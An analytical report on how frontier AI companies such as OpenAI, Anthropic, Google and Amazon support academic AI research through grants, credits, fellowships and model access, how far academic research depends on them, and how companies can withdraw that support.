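# Frontier AI companies as funders of academic AI research

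## What do frontier AI companies give academic researchers?

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The usual examples are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, which makes Gemini. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia are also relevant. All four build AI models, Amazon and Microsoft rent out the cloud computers on which much research runs, and Nvidia designs many of the chips in those computers.

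Company support means anything of value that a company gives researchers. Frontier AI companies give university researchers money, but often they instead give credits for using their own models and computers. Some also provide data, staff time or access to non-public versions of their models. Announced totals range from a few million dollars to more than $250 million, and few are entirely cash.

### Studying an AI system and using one

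Researchers can use AI models as research tools or study the models themselves. In July 2026, Anthropic offered scientists up to $50,000 in credits over six months for work on rare genetic diseases (Anthropic, 2026). In one suggested project, Claude proposes links between diseases that share a gene, and a human expert checks the evidence. Anthropic benefits if such work succeeds, because it advertises Claude. But the company has no reason to favor one gene over another, and a second laboratory can test the link without Anthropic's help.

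Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether ChatGPT makes lonely teenagers lonelier. OpenAI has a direct stake in the answer, since a bad result could drive away customers or lead to regulation. It also controls much of what the psychologist needs, because it decides who may use the model and when to replace it, and it has the records of what users typed. If OpenAI also pays for the study, the psychologist depends on it for both money and material. This is a conflict of interest, meaning a tie that could bias a researcher's judgement, whether or not it does. The same conflict arises when a company funds researchers to test its model for bias, look for dangerous behaviour or measure its effect on jobs.

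The two kinds of work overlap. Anthropic's rare-disease call also invites evaluations of how well models handle such tasks and where they fail, so a biologist who uses free credits to write one is studying Claude in that paper. Economic research is also hard to classify. A trial of job retraining doesn't test a model, but a company that may face taxes or rules over lost jobs has an interest in which remedies look promising.

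### Gifts, grants and contracts

A gift is money that a company gives a university with few or no contractual duties on either side. Google pays most of its academic awards this way. Its 2026 round typically offers up to $100,000 per award, and The Quantum Insider's *Google Seeks University Proposals for Early Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computing* describes the payments as unrestricted gifts, not research contracts. Google's *Application Companion*, a guide for applicants, explains that such a gift carries no legal requirements once the company has selected a project. Even the applicant's data-sharing plan is only a statement of current intentions.

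Researchers have that freedom only after Google selects their projects, and its criteria include fit with the company's current areas of interest, which change. In the first cycle of these awards, Google supported 95 projects in six areas with up to $150,000 each. In 2025 it supported 56 with up to $100,000 each, mostly in categories related to privacy, safety and security. The 2026 call covers only quantum computing, so a professor working on AI safety who had a category to apply under in 2025 had none in 2026.

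Amazon gives researchers both cash gifts and credits for Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud-computing business. The University of Central Florida's *Call for proposals*, a notice to staff, put the typical cash award in the autumn 2025 round of the Amazon Research Awards at $70,000 to $80,000. The maximum credits ranged from $40,000 to $250,000 depending on the topic, so the credits could be worth three times the cash. Amazon claims no intellectual property in the results. The round had 68 recipients at 49 universities in 11 countries, according to the University of Washington's *Amazon Research Awards recipients announced* (2026). The University at Albany's *Amazon Science* lists building on Trainium, Amazon's own chip for training AI, as a topic in the next call.

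A grant pays for a defined project and usually obliges the researcher to report back. In September 2026 OpenAI opened a $5 million programme on how AI affects people aged 13 to 17, with up to $1 million per project. Under the terms in *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026), recipients may have to sign a grant agreement, and they must send OpenAI an interim update in early 2027 and a final report. They need not publish, though OpenAI encourages it. A panel of the company's internal experts and advisers chooses the projects. It looks for projects that can produce trustworthy findings, whether or not those findings are favourable to AI providers, and that complement OpenAI's internal research agenda. It may prefer studies that involve ChatGPT. An earlier call for research on AI and mental health, offering up to $2 million, drew more than 1,000 applications, according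 to an OpenAI update to *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025).

Anthropic has a $5 million programme of the same kind, with applications due in September 2026. It gives teams cash, access to its models and technical help to build open-source tests of how AI affects users' well-being. ICTworks, a site about technology in international development, put the typical award at $500,000 to $1.5 million, so the programme could fund three to ten teams. It also reported that Anthropic will not veto or delay findings and that grantees must disclose the funding. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic asks researchers to count needless refusals as failures alongside harmful answers, and suggests at least 1,000 test items for simple one-turn tests. This advice is sensible, but it is also the company's own view of how to test its product fairly.

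The largest grant programme by far is Anthropic's $200 million Economic Futures Research Fund. Few details were available when Anthropic announced it in June 2026 (Fortune, 2026), but the company supplied them in July in *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026). Anthropic plans to fund mainly projects of $5 million to $30 million that test responses to AI's economic effects, and will not directly fund any below $1 million. At $5 million to $30 million each, the money would cover about seven to forty projects. A year earlier, the programme from which the fund grew had offered awards of up to $50,000, according to Anthropic's announcement at the time. The company says it found many small grants hard to manage. The change favours institutions with experience running large field trials over individual professors with smaller projects.

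A sponsored research agreement is a contract in which a company pays for a defined project and agrees in advance with the university on who may publish what, who owns the results and how either side can end the arrangement. Universities and companies negotiate these agreements individually and seldom publish them, so open calls for proposals show only similar arrangements, such as some Google awards. When Google requires researchers to use a particular product or method, it usually does not pay the award as a gift, and recipients must release their software and models as open source unless they sign a separate agreement.

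### Credits and free accounts

Credits are prepaid use of a company's models or computers, so a researcher cannot spend them on a student's salary or a rival's model. Most credits for AI models pay for use of an application programming interface (API), which lets a researcher's program send a model thousands of questions and collect the answers.

Researchers who study AI systems usually receive small amounts of credit. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in credits for research on topics such as fairness, misuse and how its models work. The credits last twelve months and are not renewed. Anthropic's equivalent programme also usually awards $1,000, for safety topics the company considers high priority, and sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week, according to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026). Researchers who use Claude as a research tool can get much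 more. In August 2026 Anthropic expanded its AI for Science programme beyond biology, offering up to $50,000 in credits per project.

Part of that fifty-fold gap may have an innocent explanation, since designing proteins can take far more computing than testing a chatbot for bias. Anthropic also approves larger sums for safety research in rare cases. But the programme with the larger awards, AI for Science, is also the one that brings Anthropic good publicity. Under its rules, recipients take part in Anthropic's surveys and interviews and let the company use their names and photographs in advertising.

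Announcements often call credits "funding" or "a gift", which makes them easy to mistake for cash. In mid-2026 Anthropic committed C$10 million to Canadian research and named eight recipients. The introduction to the University of Saskatchewan's *USask to receive funding to advance Canadian AI research* announces $1 million for the university without mentioning that it is in credits. *Anthropic commits $10 million to Canadian institutions for AI research*, from the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, reports that each of the eight gets $1 million in Claude credits. The University of Toronto Data Sciences Institute's *DSI to lead initiative awarding $1M in Anthropic Claude AI credits* describes the donation as a gift. The university chooses which projects get the credits through a competition with a scientific review panel. The credits are worth $1 million at Anthropic's own prices, but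 supplying them probably costs the company less.

Free accounts give researchers the chat product and its tools instead of metered access to the model. OpenAI announced the largest such scheme on 29 July 2026. It will give 100,000 academics free use of ChatGPT through 2027, starting with 10,000 that summer, as Axios reported in *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). At first, only people at degree-granting institutions with high research activity qualify. Each may invite up to four collaborators, who count towards the total. In August, Anthropic offered 10,000 places for a year. Standard places are free, and places with five times the standard usage allowance cost $15 a month.

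Other companies supply computing or models. Microsoft began a programme in 2023 that let academics use AI models on its Azure cloud. Meta began releasing its Llama models with open weights that year, so researchers can download the trained parameters and run the models without Meta's continuing consent. By May 2026 the family foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had given universities and research institutes $108.3 million of computing time, according to Observer. This donation came from the foundation, not Nvidia, but the foundation bought the time from CoreWeave, a cloud company that runs on Nvidia technology and in which Nvidia had invested $2 billion in January 2026.

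### Special access, data and fellowships

Special model access lets researchers use models, or less restricted versions of models, that ordinary customers cannot buy. It has no list price, so its value is hard to estimate. Anthropic reserves its non-public models for a very small number of partners who test them before release, and does not offer them through its free-credit programme. In biology, where the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons, OpenAI gives selected institutions more detailed answers than it gives the public. Anthropic's Fable models block professional biology queries, and by August 2026 the company had enrolled the first life scientists in a scheme, set up with the US government, that lets them use its Mythos models instead.

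Company data can be as hard to replace. OpenAI reported in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* that about 1.3 million people a week use ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics, a count nobody outside the company could have made. Anthropic shares some of its figures through the Anthropic Economic Index, a continuing analysis of how people use Claude at work, and a study of Canada was based on the March 2026 edition. The index lets economists see things that a household survey would miss, but Anthropic runs the analysis and chooses what to release.

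Fellowships fund individuals, usually doctoral students, and often pair them with a company scientist. The Amazon AI PhD Fellowship is worth $68 million over the academic years 2025–26 and 2026–27. Of this, $20 million goes to students and $48 million is AWS credits, according to Amazon Science, the company's research site, and UCLA Samueli's *15 UCLA Engineering Doctoral Students Named Amazon AI Fellows*. About 70 percent of the fellowship's value is therefore credit for Amazon's own cloud. The universities chose the fellows under Amazon's guidance, and each fellow has an Amazon mentor. Google's 2026 doctoral fellowship pays up to $85,000 a year, according to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's notice *2026 Google PhD Fellowship Program*.

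Anthropic's fellowship is shorter and ties researchers more closely to the company. For four months, Anthropic gives each fellow a stipend and about $15,000 a month of computing, and fellows choose from project ideas that its researchers pitch. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 65% have published work from their fellowship. Over 35% of those in past cohorts went on to join Anthropic full-time. The fellowship can therefore lead a young researcher to a good job, but it also means that former fellows may not all be independent critics of Anthropic.

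### What the announced totals contain

OpenAI's totals are the hardest to break down by type of support. In March 2025 it launched NextGenAI, a consortium with 15 institutions, including Harvard, MIT, Oxford and the Boston Public Library. *Introducing NextGenAI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the company's $50 million as research grants, funding for computing and API access, but doesn't give a figure for each. Most of the projects it lists use AI rather than study it. For example, Oxford's Bodleian Library uses OpenAI's models to transcribe rare texts.

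In July 2026 OpenAI described a total of more than $250 million for outside research through 2027. That total includes NextGenAI's $50 million, the free accounts, and OpenAI's work with the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which brings AI to national laboratories and universities. OpenAI has put no dollar value on the accounts, and it is unclear how much of the total universities could spend on staff.

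| Programme | Date | Announced size | Cash or credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, NextGenAI | March 2025 | $50 million | Grants, computing and API access; no split |
| OpenAI, outside scientific research | July 2026, through 2027 | Over $250 million, including NextGenAI | No split |
| OpenAI, AI and teenagers | September 2026 | $5 million | Cash grants |
| Anthropic, Economic Futures Research Fund | June 2026 | $200 million | Project grants; no mention of model credits |
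| BetaKit on Anthropic in Canada | Mid-2026 | C$10 million | $1 million in credits to each of eight institutions |
| Anthropic, well-being | 2026 | $5 million | Cash, model access and technical help; no split |
| The Quantum Insider on Google's academic awards | 2026 | Typically up to $100,000 each | Cash gifts |
| University at Albany on Amazon Research Awards | Spring 2026 | $50,000–$80,000 each | Cash gifts, with credits on top |
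| UCLA Samueli on Amazon's PhD fellowship | 2025–2027 | $68 million | $20 million for students, $48 million in credits |

OpenAI says it supports academic research because it wants to give researchers capable tools and let them choose the questions, and because their feedback shows where its models fall short. Anthropic's stated reason is that governments and firms need evidence about which economic policies work before disruption arrives. The Next Web's *Anthropic commits $10 million to Canadian AI research across eight institutions* takes a less generous view of the Canadian credits, saying the company is "building distribution and dependency" across business, government and universities. Both accounts can be true, since a scientist who gets help from Claude this year is also more likely to build next year's work around it.

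Frontier AI companies give academic researchers less restricted models, usage data that only the developer holds, and enough computing power for experiments beyond a department's budget. Few researchers could get these elsewhere. Company funding can also come faster than federal grants. In one successful application that Google reprints as an example, a team planning a national survey of young people and AI wrote that federal funding was too slow for such a fast-changing subject.

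## How much of academic AI research depends on these companies?

Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the centre of AI research has moved from universities to private laboratories, which have the data, computing power and engineers. This could make frontier AI companies the de facto funders of academic AI research, in the sense that the field depends on them. The evidence for this dependence is poor for money, better for computing, and strongest for access to the models themselves.

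### Who pays for the papers

AI researchers publish much of their best work at annual conferences, and their papers normally acknowledge their funders at the end. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) used these acknowledgements to trace the funding of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. They took the funders' names from Scopus, a large publication database, and separated businesses from public and non-profit bodies, partly by hand and partly with name-matching software.

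Between 2018 and 2022, 10% of the papers named industry funding and 51% named public or non-profit funding. The rest named no funder. Industry's share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. When Gnewuch and Ruas also included papers linked to these by citation, the most common funders were all public and European: the EU's Horizon 2020 programme, Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and the German Research Foundation.

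The 10% figure is a lower bound on industry support. Authors sometimes forget to thank a funder, and a professor who tested a model with free credits may not think of them as funding. Gnewuch and Ruas also counted a funder as absent when they could not tell what kind of organization it was. But "industry" here means any business, including car makers, so the share from frontier AI companies could be smaller than 10%. The database also lacked NeurIPS, the best-attended AI conference, so Gnewuch and Ruas used a smaller one instead.

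Data that end in 2022 don't show how much academic AI research depends on these companies in 2026. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and NextGenAI and Anthropic's Economic Futures Research Fund started years later. Public funding has also changed. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) made about a fifth fewer new grants in fiscal 2025.

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives newer figures for a narrower field. Foundation models are large models, like those behind ChatGPT, that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The team used GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, to extract funding details from about 6,500 papers on foundation models from 2022 to 2024. Among the 998 papers where it found the type of funder, 85% had government funding and 29% had corporate funding, with some having both.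 Excluding papers that name no funder, the industry share in the older study is about 16%.

Corporate funding may well have grown, and it would probably be more common in research on the kind of product these companies make. But the 29% figure is rough. The software found funding details in only 15% of the papers, compared with 61% in the older study. When the software was checked on a different detail, the number of chips used, it found that number in 116 of 312 papers, while two researchers found it in 172.

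Counting papers also gives a travel grant the same weight as a five-year award, a problem that spending data avoid. US universities spent $3.96 billion on research in computer and information sciences in fiscal 2024, according to *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population*, a table from the US government's science statistics office (NCSES). The federal government paid $2.60 billion of that and the universities $857 million. Businesses paid $188 million, or 4.8%. That is slightly less than the 5.4% they paid across all fields of university research, so computer science does not stand out for its dependence on corporate money.

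This count misses some company support. Under NCSES's *FY 2025 HERD Standard Form Questionnaire*, universities report gifts that pass through their charitable foundations as institutional money or under other sources, so a company's gift could end up there. The survey covers research spending that universities account for separately (NCSES 2025), so donated credits probably don't appear either. Even if companies had provided all the nonfederal money, the federal government would still have paid for about two-thirds of the research.

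| Source | What it measures | Period | Industry | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gnewuch and Ruas | Papers at ten AI conferences | 2018–2022 | 10% | 51%, including non-profits |
| Hao and colleagues | Foundation-model papers with a known type of funder | 2022–2024 | 29% | 85% |
| NCSES | US university spending on computer science research | Fiscal 2024 | 5% | 66%, federal only |

### Company programmes next to public budgets

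The largest company announcements add up to less than one public agency spends on AI research in a year. OpenAI's $250 million, Anthropic's $200 million economics fund and Amazon's $68 million for doctoral students total about $518 million, which the companies will spread over several years. The National Science Foundation (NSF) spends $700 million a year on AI researchers and research infrastructure, according to *NSF Brief February 2026* (2026) from AAU, an association of leading American research universities.

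Neither total is purely research money. The companies' total includes free accounts and cloud credits, and NSF's includes education and access to computers. Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis* gives a stricter figure for NSF of $494 million for "core AI" in the 2025 budget plans. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates research on information technology, uses that label for work mainly about AI and reports separately on projects where AI is secondary. Even on the stricter count, NSF would outspend the three company programmes combined in little more than a year. The same plans gave about $1.1 billion more for core AI to five other agencies, including the defence research agency DARPA and the National Institutes of Health, though universities would not get all of it.

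The balance between government and company funding could shift quickly. The 2026 budget proposal would cut NSF's computing directorate from $852 million to $345 million, according to NCSES's *Federal budget authority for General science and basic research*. A company can already match the government on a single project. NSF put $75 million and Nvidia $77 million into a project to build open AI models for science, led by the non-profit Allen Institute for AI.

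Among the seven largest computing departments in CRA's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, an annual survey of North American computing departments, the median department spent $25.4 million of outside funding on research. A $100,000 award from Google is 0.4% of that. Losing it would barely affect the department's research budget, but the professor who holds it might have to let a student go.

### Whose papers other researchers read

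Even if companies provide a small share of the funding, the research they fund could receive a large share of the citations. In the Gnewuch and Ruas data, the median paper with industry funding had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with no funding.

They also report that 12% of industry-funded papers had high citation impact, against 4% of publicly funded and 2% of unfunded ones. This comparison is weaker than it looks because each group had a different citation threshold. The threshold was the group's h5-index, the largest number *h* such that *h* papers have at least *h* citations each, and the reported percentages are that number divided by the number of papers in the group. A paper therefore needed 570 citations to count as high-impact if it was industry-funded and 893 if it was publicly funded.

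The medians don't have this problem, but they don't establish that the funding caused the citations, because companies may pick researchers who are already well known. The overall link between funding type and citations is also weak. Gnewuch and Ruas found a correlation of 0.133 and took this to mean that funding type explains 13.3% of the variation in citations, but that share is usually calculated by squaring the correlation, which gives less than 2%.

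Their title also mentions "greater insularity". Industry-funded papers do cite one another more than other papers cite them, by about 2 percentage points, but the equivalent gap is even larger for publicly funded papers and for unfunded papers. Between 2018 and 2022, the share of references in publicly funded papers that went to industry-funded work rose by 44%. Part of the reason may be that companies publish widely used tools such as PyTorch, a software library from Meta that many researchers use to build their models. Researchers can rely on a company's work in this way without its funding or approval.

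### Ties over a career

A paper's acknowledgements cover only that paper, so they would not show that a professor had held a company's fellowship as a student, worked there for a summer and later consulted for it. The best-known attempt to count such ties is *The Grey Hoodie Project* by Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), which compares technology companies with the tobacco industry. They searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for links to 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI but not Anthropic, which did not yet exist.

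Abdalla and Abdalla could find direct funding information for 149 professors, 77 of whom (52%) had at some point received a grant or award from one of the companies. Of the 33 in this group who had published on AI ethics, 19 (58%) had received such funding. When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted doctoral funding and past jobs, including internships, the shares rose to 84% of all professors with known histories and 97% (32 of 33) of those who had published on AI ethics.

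The best-known figure, 97%, is probably too high. A single line on a CV is enough to confirm a tie, but ruling one out takes a fairly complete CV, so the professors whose histories remained unknown may well have had fewer ties than the others. If none of the ethicists with unknown histories had a tie, the share would be 65%. The count also treats an internship from decades ago the same as a current grant. Abdalla and Abdalla warn that four elite universities can't represent all academics, and they don't accuse the professors of bias. Later users have been less careful. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reproduces their chart with a caption about "the large majority of academic CS faculty", as if it covered the whole profession.

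Even by the most cautious count, 47% of the 267 professors had a tie to a large technology company in 2020. Ties this common are relevant to the field's independence, but they do not show that the companies were paying for the professors' work at the time.

### Computing power

Researchers train and run AI models mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% of researchers had no budget for cloud computing. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 17.1 million H100s, a powerful Nvidia GPU. The stock had been more than tripling each year.

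Companies also build far more notable AI models than universities do. Of the 95 released in 2025, companies built 87 and universities built one, and most of the others were collaborations between the two. The research group Epoch AI chooses these models by hand, for reasons such as record performance or high citation counts, so the list doesn't include every model. But no plausible change to it would bring universities close to the companies' total.

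Academics wrote 68% of AI publications in 2024, and companies wrote 11%. Most research needs far less computing power than a frontier company has. Hao and colleagues found that the median accepted paper on foundation models used four GPUs. Among 2025 language-processing papers that reported how many GPUs they used, 12% used nine or more, according to *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026).

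These low numbers may mean that four GPUs are enough for most good questions. They may also mean that researchers with four GPUs only ask questions that four GPUs can answer, so experiments that would have needed a thousand never reach a conference. Both are probably true to some degree. Hao and colleagues found that only 13% of the papers were about pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, and that these papers used significantly more GPUs than the others. Researchers have to study that stage to learn how a dangerous behavior first forms in a very large model, but universities can seldom afford to do so at full scale.

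Researchers can also get extra computing from public programmes and from their own universities. A pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US public programme that lends computing to researchers, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, and in September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million to set up a permanent operations centre. Universities that buy their own machines still depend on Nvidia, which made all ten of the most common GPU types in the foundation-model papers. But cloud credits expire, while a university can keep using chips it owns even if Nvidia loses interest in the research.

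### Access to closed models

A closed model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, runs only on computers that its developer controls or has licensed. Researchers can send it questions and get answers, but they never hold the trained parameters. They can't rebuild the model either, because the developer keeps the training data and code. Stanford HAI found that 80 of 95 notable models in 2025 came without their training code. Developers offered 45 of them through an API, the most common way to release a model.

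A professor who loses a Google award can apply to NSF, but a closed model is harder to replace. Microsoft's cloud also offers OpenAI's models, and Amazon's and Google's offer Anthropic's, but only with the developer's agreement. Even when an NSF grant pays for using an OpenAI model, the access has to be bought from OpenAI or a company it licenses. For research that needs a closed model, the developer therefore matters more as a supplier than as a funder, and it would control access even if it gave researchers no free credits.

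Many researchers avoid the problem by choosing other models. Hao and colleagues found that Meta's open-weight Llama models appeared most often in foundation-model papers, followed by OpenAI's closed GPT models. Open-weight models work well for studying how language models in general store facts or pick up biases, but they can't substitute for a specific product that millions of people use when the research question is about that product.

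For most academic AI research, "de facto funder" overstates the companies' role. Governments provide more of the funding, and researchers often need only a few GPUs and an open-weight model. The phrase is more accurate for experiments at the scale of a frontier company, and it understates the dependence of research on closed products. For example, a psychologist studying whether ChatGPT makes lonely teenagers lonelier could pay for the whole study with NSF money and ask volunteers to share their chats, but only OpenAI has the records to show whether those volunteers are typical of its teenage users.

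## What can a company withdraw, and on what terms?

OpenAI can withdraw support in several ways from a psychologist who studies ChatGPT with free credits. It can end the award early, or let it run out and refuse a second one. It can change the terms for using the credits, or close the account that holds them. It can also retire the model in the middle of the study without changing the award or the account.

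Nearly all company support is revocable, meaning that the company can end it or decline to renew it at its own discretion, since no company promises to fund a professor indefinitely. Programmes differ in how much a researcher can lose during an award, how much warning the company must give, and whether the researcher can appeal.

### How support ends

Ending an award early does the most damage when the company has not yet handed over what it promised. A university that has already received a cheque can keep paying a student from it, but credits stay in an account the company runs, so the company can cancel any the researcher has not used.

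Declining to renew is easier for the company, because it breaks no promise and usually needs no explanation. Anthropic reserves the right to reject applications to its External Researcher Access Program for any reason, and does not explain individual decisions. A researcher who asks for a second $1,000 and hears nothing can't tell whether the company disliked the first paper or had thousands of other applications.

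A company can also change the terms of an award without ending the award. OpenAI's *Service credit terms*, updated in January 2026, allow the company to post a new version on its website at any time, and anyone who uses a credit after that accepts the new version. A doctoral student halfway through an experiment would have to agree or leave the remaining credits unused.

Companies close accounts mainly for breaches of their usage policies, which also apply to paying customers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic exempts people who hold free research credits. This is a particular problem for red-teamers, who deliberately try to make a model misbehave, because their prompts look like the abuse that the policies forbid. Anthropic takes action when an organization's rate of violations passes a threshold. In its *Researcher Access Program application*, OpenAI invites safety researchers who think they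 were suspended by mistake to appeal through its help centre.

Anthropic grants some exemptions, but only to close collaborators of its employees, and an employee has to start the approval process. It points other researchers who study jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) to a separate bug bounty programme. So an outside red-teamer's surest protection is to work with someone at the company whose model they are testing. Anthropic also recommends that a research programme with many collaborators share one account, which is convenient but means that everyone would lose access if Anthropic closed it.

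When a company retires a model, it affects every user, whoever paid for the access. Suppose the psychologist finds in March that ChatGPT encourages lonely teenagers to avoid their friends, and OpenAI replaces the model in June. Other researchers can no longer check the result on that model, and OpenAI can truthfully reply that the finding concerns an old product. Anthropic lets researchers request access to some retired models in special cases, at standard prices, but it decides which models and cases qualify.

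### What the programme terms allow

Special access to unreleased models is the easiest support to end. In December 2024 OpenAI invited safety researchers to test unreleased models, including o3-mini. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) allowed the company to stop providing any feature without prior notice. Some of this is reasonable, because a company that discovers a dangerous flaw in an unreleased model may need to switch it off that day. But it would be hard for a student to plan a thesis around such access.

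Credits are only slightly more secure. The rules of Anthropic's AI for Science programme allow the company to cancel, change or suspend it "in its sole discretion", and participants agree not to bring any claim over such a decision. For other claims, Anthropic limits its liability to the value of the credits or $1,000, whichever is less, so a team with a $50,000 award could generally recover no more than 2% of it. Anthropic does not specify in the rules whether cancelling the programme would also cancel credits already in a researcher's account. Its help page for the safety credits has no cancellation clause, but it gives no end date either.

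OpenAI's written terms give it somewhat narrower power over credits. It may suspend or terminate a balance in accordance with its service agreement with the user. But researchers don't own the credits, can't transfer them, and can't exchange them for cash unless the law requires it.

Companies usually share data under a contract that binds both sides. In a call for its Economic Research Exchange, OpenAI (2026) offered economists approved data on how people use its tools, under a non-disclosure agreement. Each project would also get a one-time grant of $25,000 and $7,500 a month for a research assistant. Over a year the monthly payments would total $90,000, and OpenAI would still hold most of that money when the work began. Even after selecting a project, OpenAI is not bound by the call until both sides sign a written agreement.

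The economists would keep their independence in design and analysis, but would have to coordinate publication through an agreed OpenAI review. Losing the data could hurt them more than losing the money, because if access ended after the first draft, they could not run an extra test that a journal referee asked for.

A sponsored research agreement can protect a project better, because the university can ask for a notice period and for payment of costs it can no longer avoid, such as a student's stipend for the rest of the year. Outsiders can rarely check whether the university got either.

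A gift is the safest form of funding, because once a company has paid it, the company can only decline to give another. A downloaded open-weight model is even safer for research that can use one.

The table ranks the forms of support from easiest to hardest to end.

| Support | What the company can do during the award | What it can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Access to unreleased models | Stop it without notice | Withhold the next model |
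| Credits | Cancel the programme, change the terms or close the account | Refuse another award |
| Company data | End access, subject to the contract | Refuse further access |
| Grant paid in instalments | Hold back later payments, subject to the agreement | Refuse another grant |
| Sponsored research agreement | End it on the agreed terms | Decline a new contract |
| Gift already paid | Very little | Decline to give again |
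| Downloaded open-weight model | Nothing to that copy | Stop releasing new versions |

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, draw a similar line between money and credits. They distinguish two kinds of authority over tests of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Design authority is the power to decide what to test and how, and infrastructure authority is control over the computing, data, funding and model access that the test needs. An evaluator holds infrastructure authority only if it controls these resources for the funded period and the provider can't withdraw them at its discretion. They therefore count philanthropic grants as held by the evaluator and provider credits as only partly held.

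Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and three joint tests by the international network of government AI safety institutes. In one of those tests, in 2025, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran the models itself. In the cases they examined, evaluators who had authority over a test's design but not over the infrastructure never had more than partial independence.

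That result follows partly from the definitions. Adan and colleagues ask whether evaluators can test a system aggressively without risking their access, and an evaluator whose access the provider can end at will fails that part. The distinction is still useful because it depends on who can withdraw a resource, so no one has to guess the provider's intentions. But it applies only to the funded period. A one-year grant counts as held by the evaluator even if the work needs five years of funding.

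### How long the support lasts

Many programmes don't specify how long their support for researchers will last. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined the public terms of ten programmes that offer academics AI models or the computing to use them. OpenAI ran two of the programmes, Anthropic ran four, universities or a university consortium ran three, and a US public agency ran one. Lavinda saved the documents on 19 September 2026 and coded them in two separate passes with the help of AI models.

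In both passes, six of the ten programmes stated no duration. These may not be the same six that companies run. Results from the two passes often differed on questions of interpretation, such as who bears liability for misuse, but matched completely on duration, which readers can easily check. Nine programmes stated who could apply. Lavinda had expected hidden conditions for applicants but found only three, so the gaps mostly concerned what happens after a researcher wins an award.

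A missing end date could help a researcher if the credits last until they are spent, but it also leaves the researcher with no date to cite if the company ends them sooner. In *Researcher Access Program API Grant Expired in 6 month?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, the user powenlo1991 reported that a $5,000 award from July 2024 seemed to have expired after six months, in the middle of the project, when the user had expected twelve. This is a single, unresolved complaint, possibly about a billing error, but it shows why researchers need a clear date and a person to ask.

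Delays at the university can also use up part of an award that has a fixed end date. Lavinda followed a request to a US university for permission to use a 25-seat AI workspace that a provider had already awarded. Eighteen days later, the university had sent only an automated ticket.

OpenAI's research credits expire after twelve months, and a student may not be able to replace them quickly. OpenAI reviews applications every three months and delivers credits four to six weeks after a decision. A student whose credits ran out in April would wait for the June review and then another month or more, if OpenAI accepted a second application.

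Short awards also add up to a larger risk than each one suggests. Suppose a five-year doctorate depends on twelve-month awards. The first award covers the first year, so the student needs four renewals. If each renewal is 80% likely once the student has won the one before, the chance of an unbroken run is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41, or 41%.

If a student needs five years of support from one-year awards, and each renewal is 80% likely, the student has about a three in five chance of losing support at least once. Each renewal would have to be about 95% likely for the student to have an 80% chance of five unbroken years. Longer awards help more than slightly better odds of renewal. At the same 80% renewal rate, a student on two-year awards needs two renewals and has a 64% chance of unbroken support, while a student on three-year awards needs one renewal and has an 80% chance.

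The 80% renewal rate is an assumption, as these companies don't normally publish their rates. The calculation also assumes that every student has the same chance of renewal. If a company always renewed the same four students in five and never renewed the fifth, 80% would be funded for all five years. The true figure may well lie between 41% and 80%, because a student who has won one renewal has shown that the project suits the company. But a change in the company's priorities could end every student's award in the same year, and a department can't protect itself by spreading its students across several awards from the same company.

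### What companies have withdrawn

The best-documented withdrawals come from social media companies. Researchers depended on those companies for data much as they now depend on AI companies for closed models.

In 2020 Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University ran the Ad Observatory, which studied political advertising on Facebook. Volunteers installed a browser extension that sent the researchers the political ads they saw on the site. Two weeks before that year's presidential election, Facebook sent the researchers a cease-and-desist letter demanding that they stop using the extension and take down their earlier results, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which helped to represent them. According to *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy* (Clark 2021), written by a Facebook product director, the company gave them 45 days to comply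 and kept negotiating after the deadline. It disabled their accounts in August 2021.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) says Facebook sued the observatory, but this appears to be wrong. Clark and the researchers' lawyers both described a legal demand followed by account closures, and neither mentioned a lawsuit.

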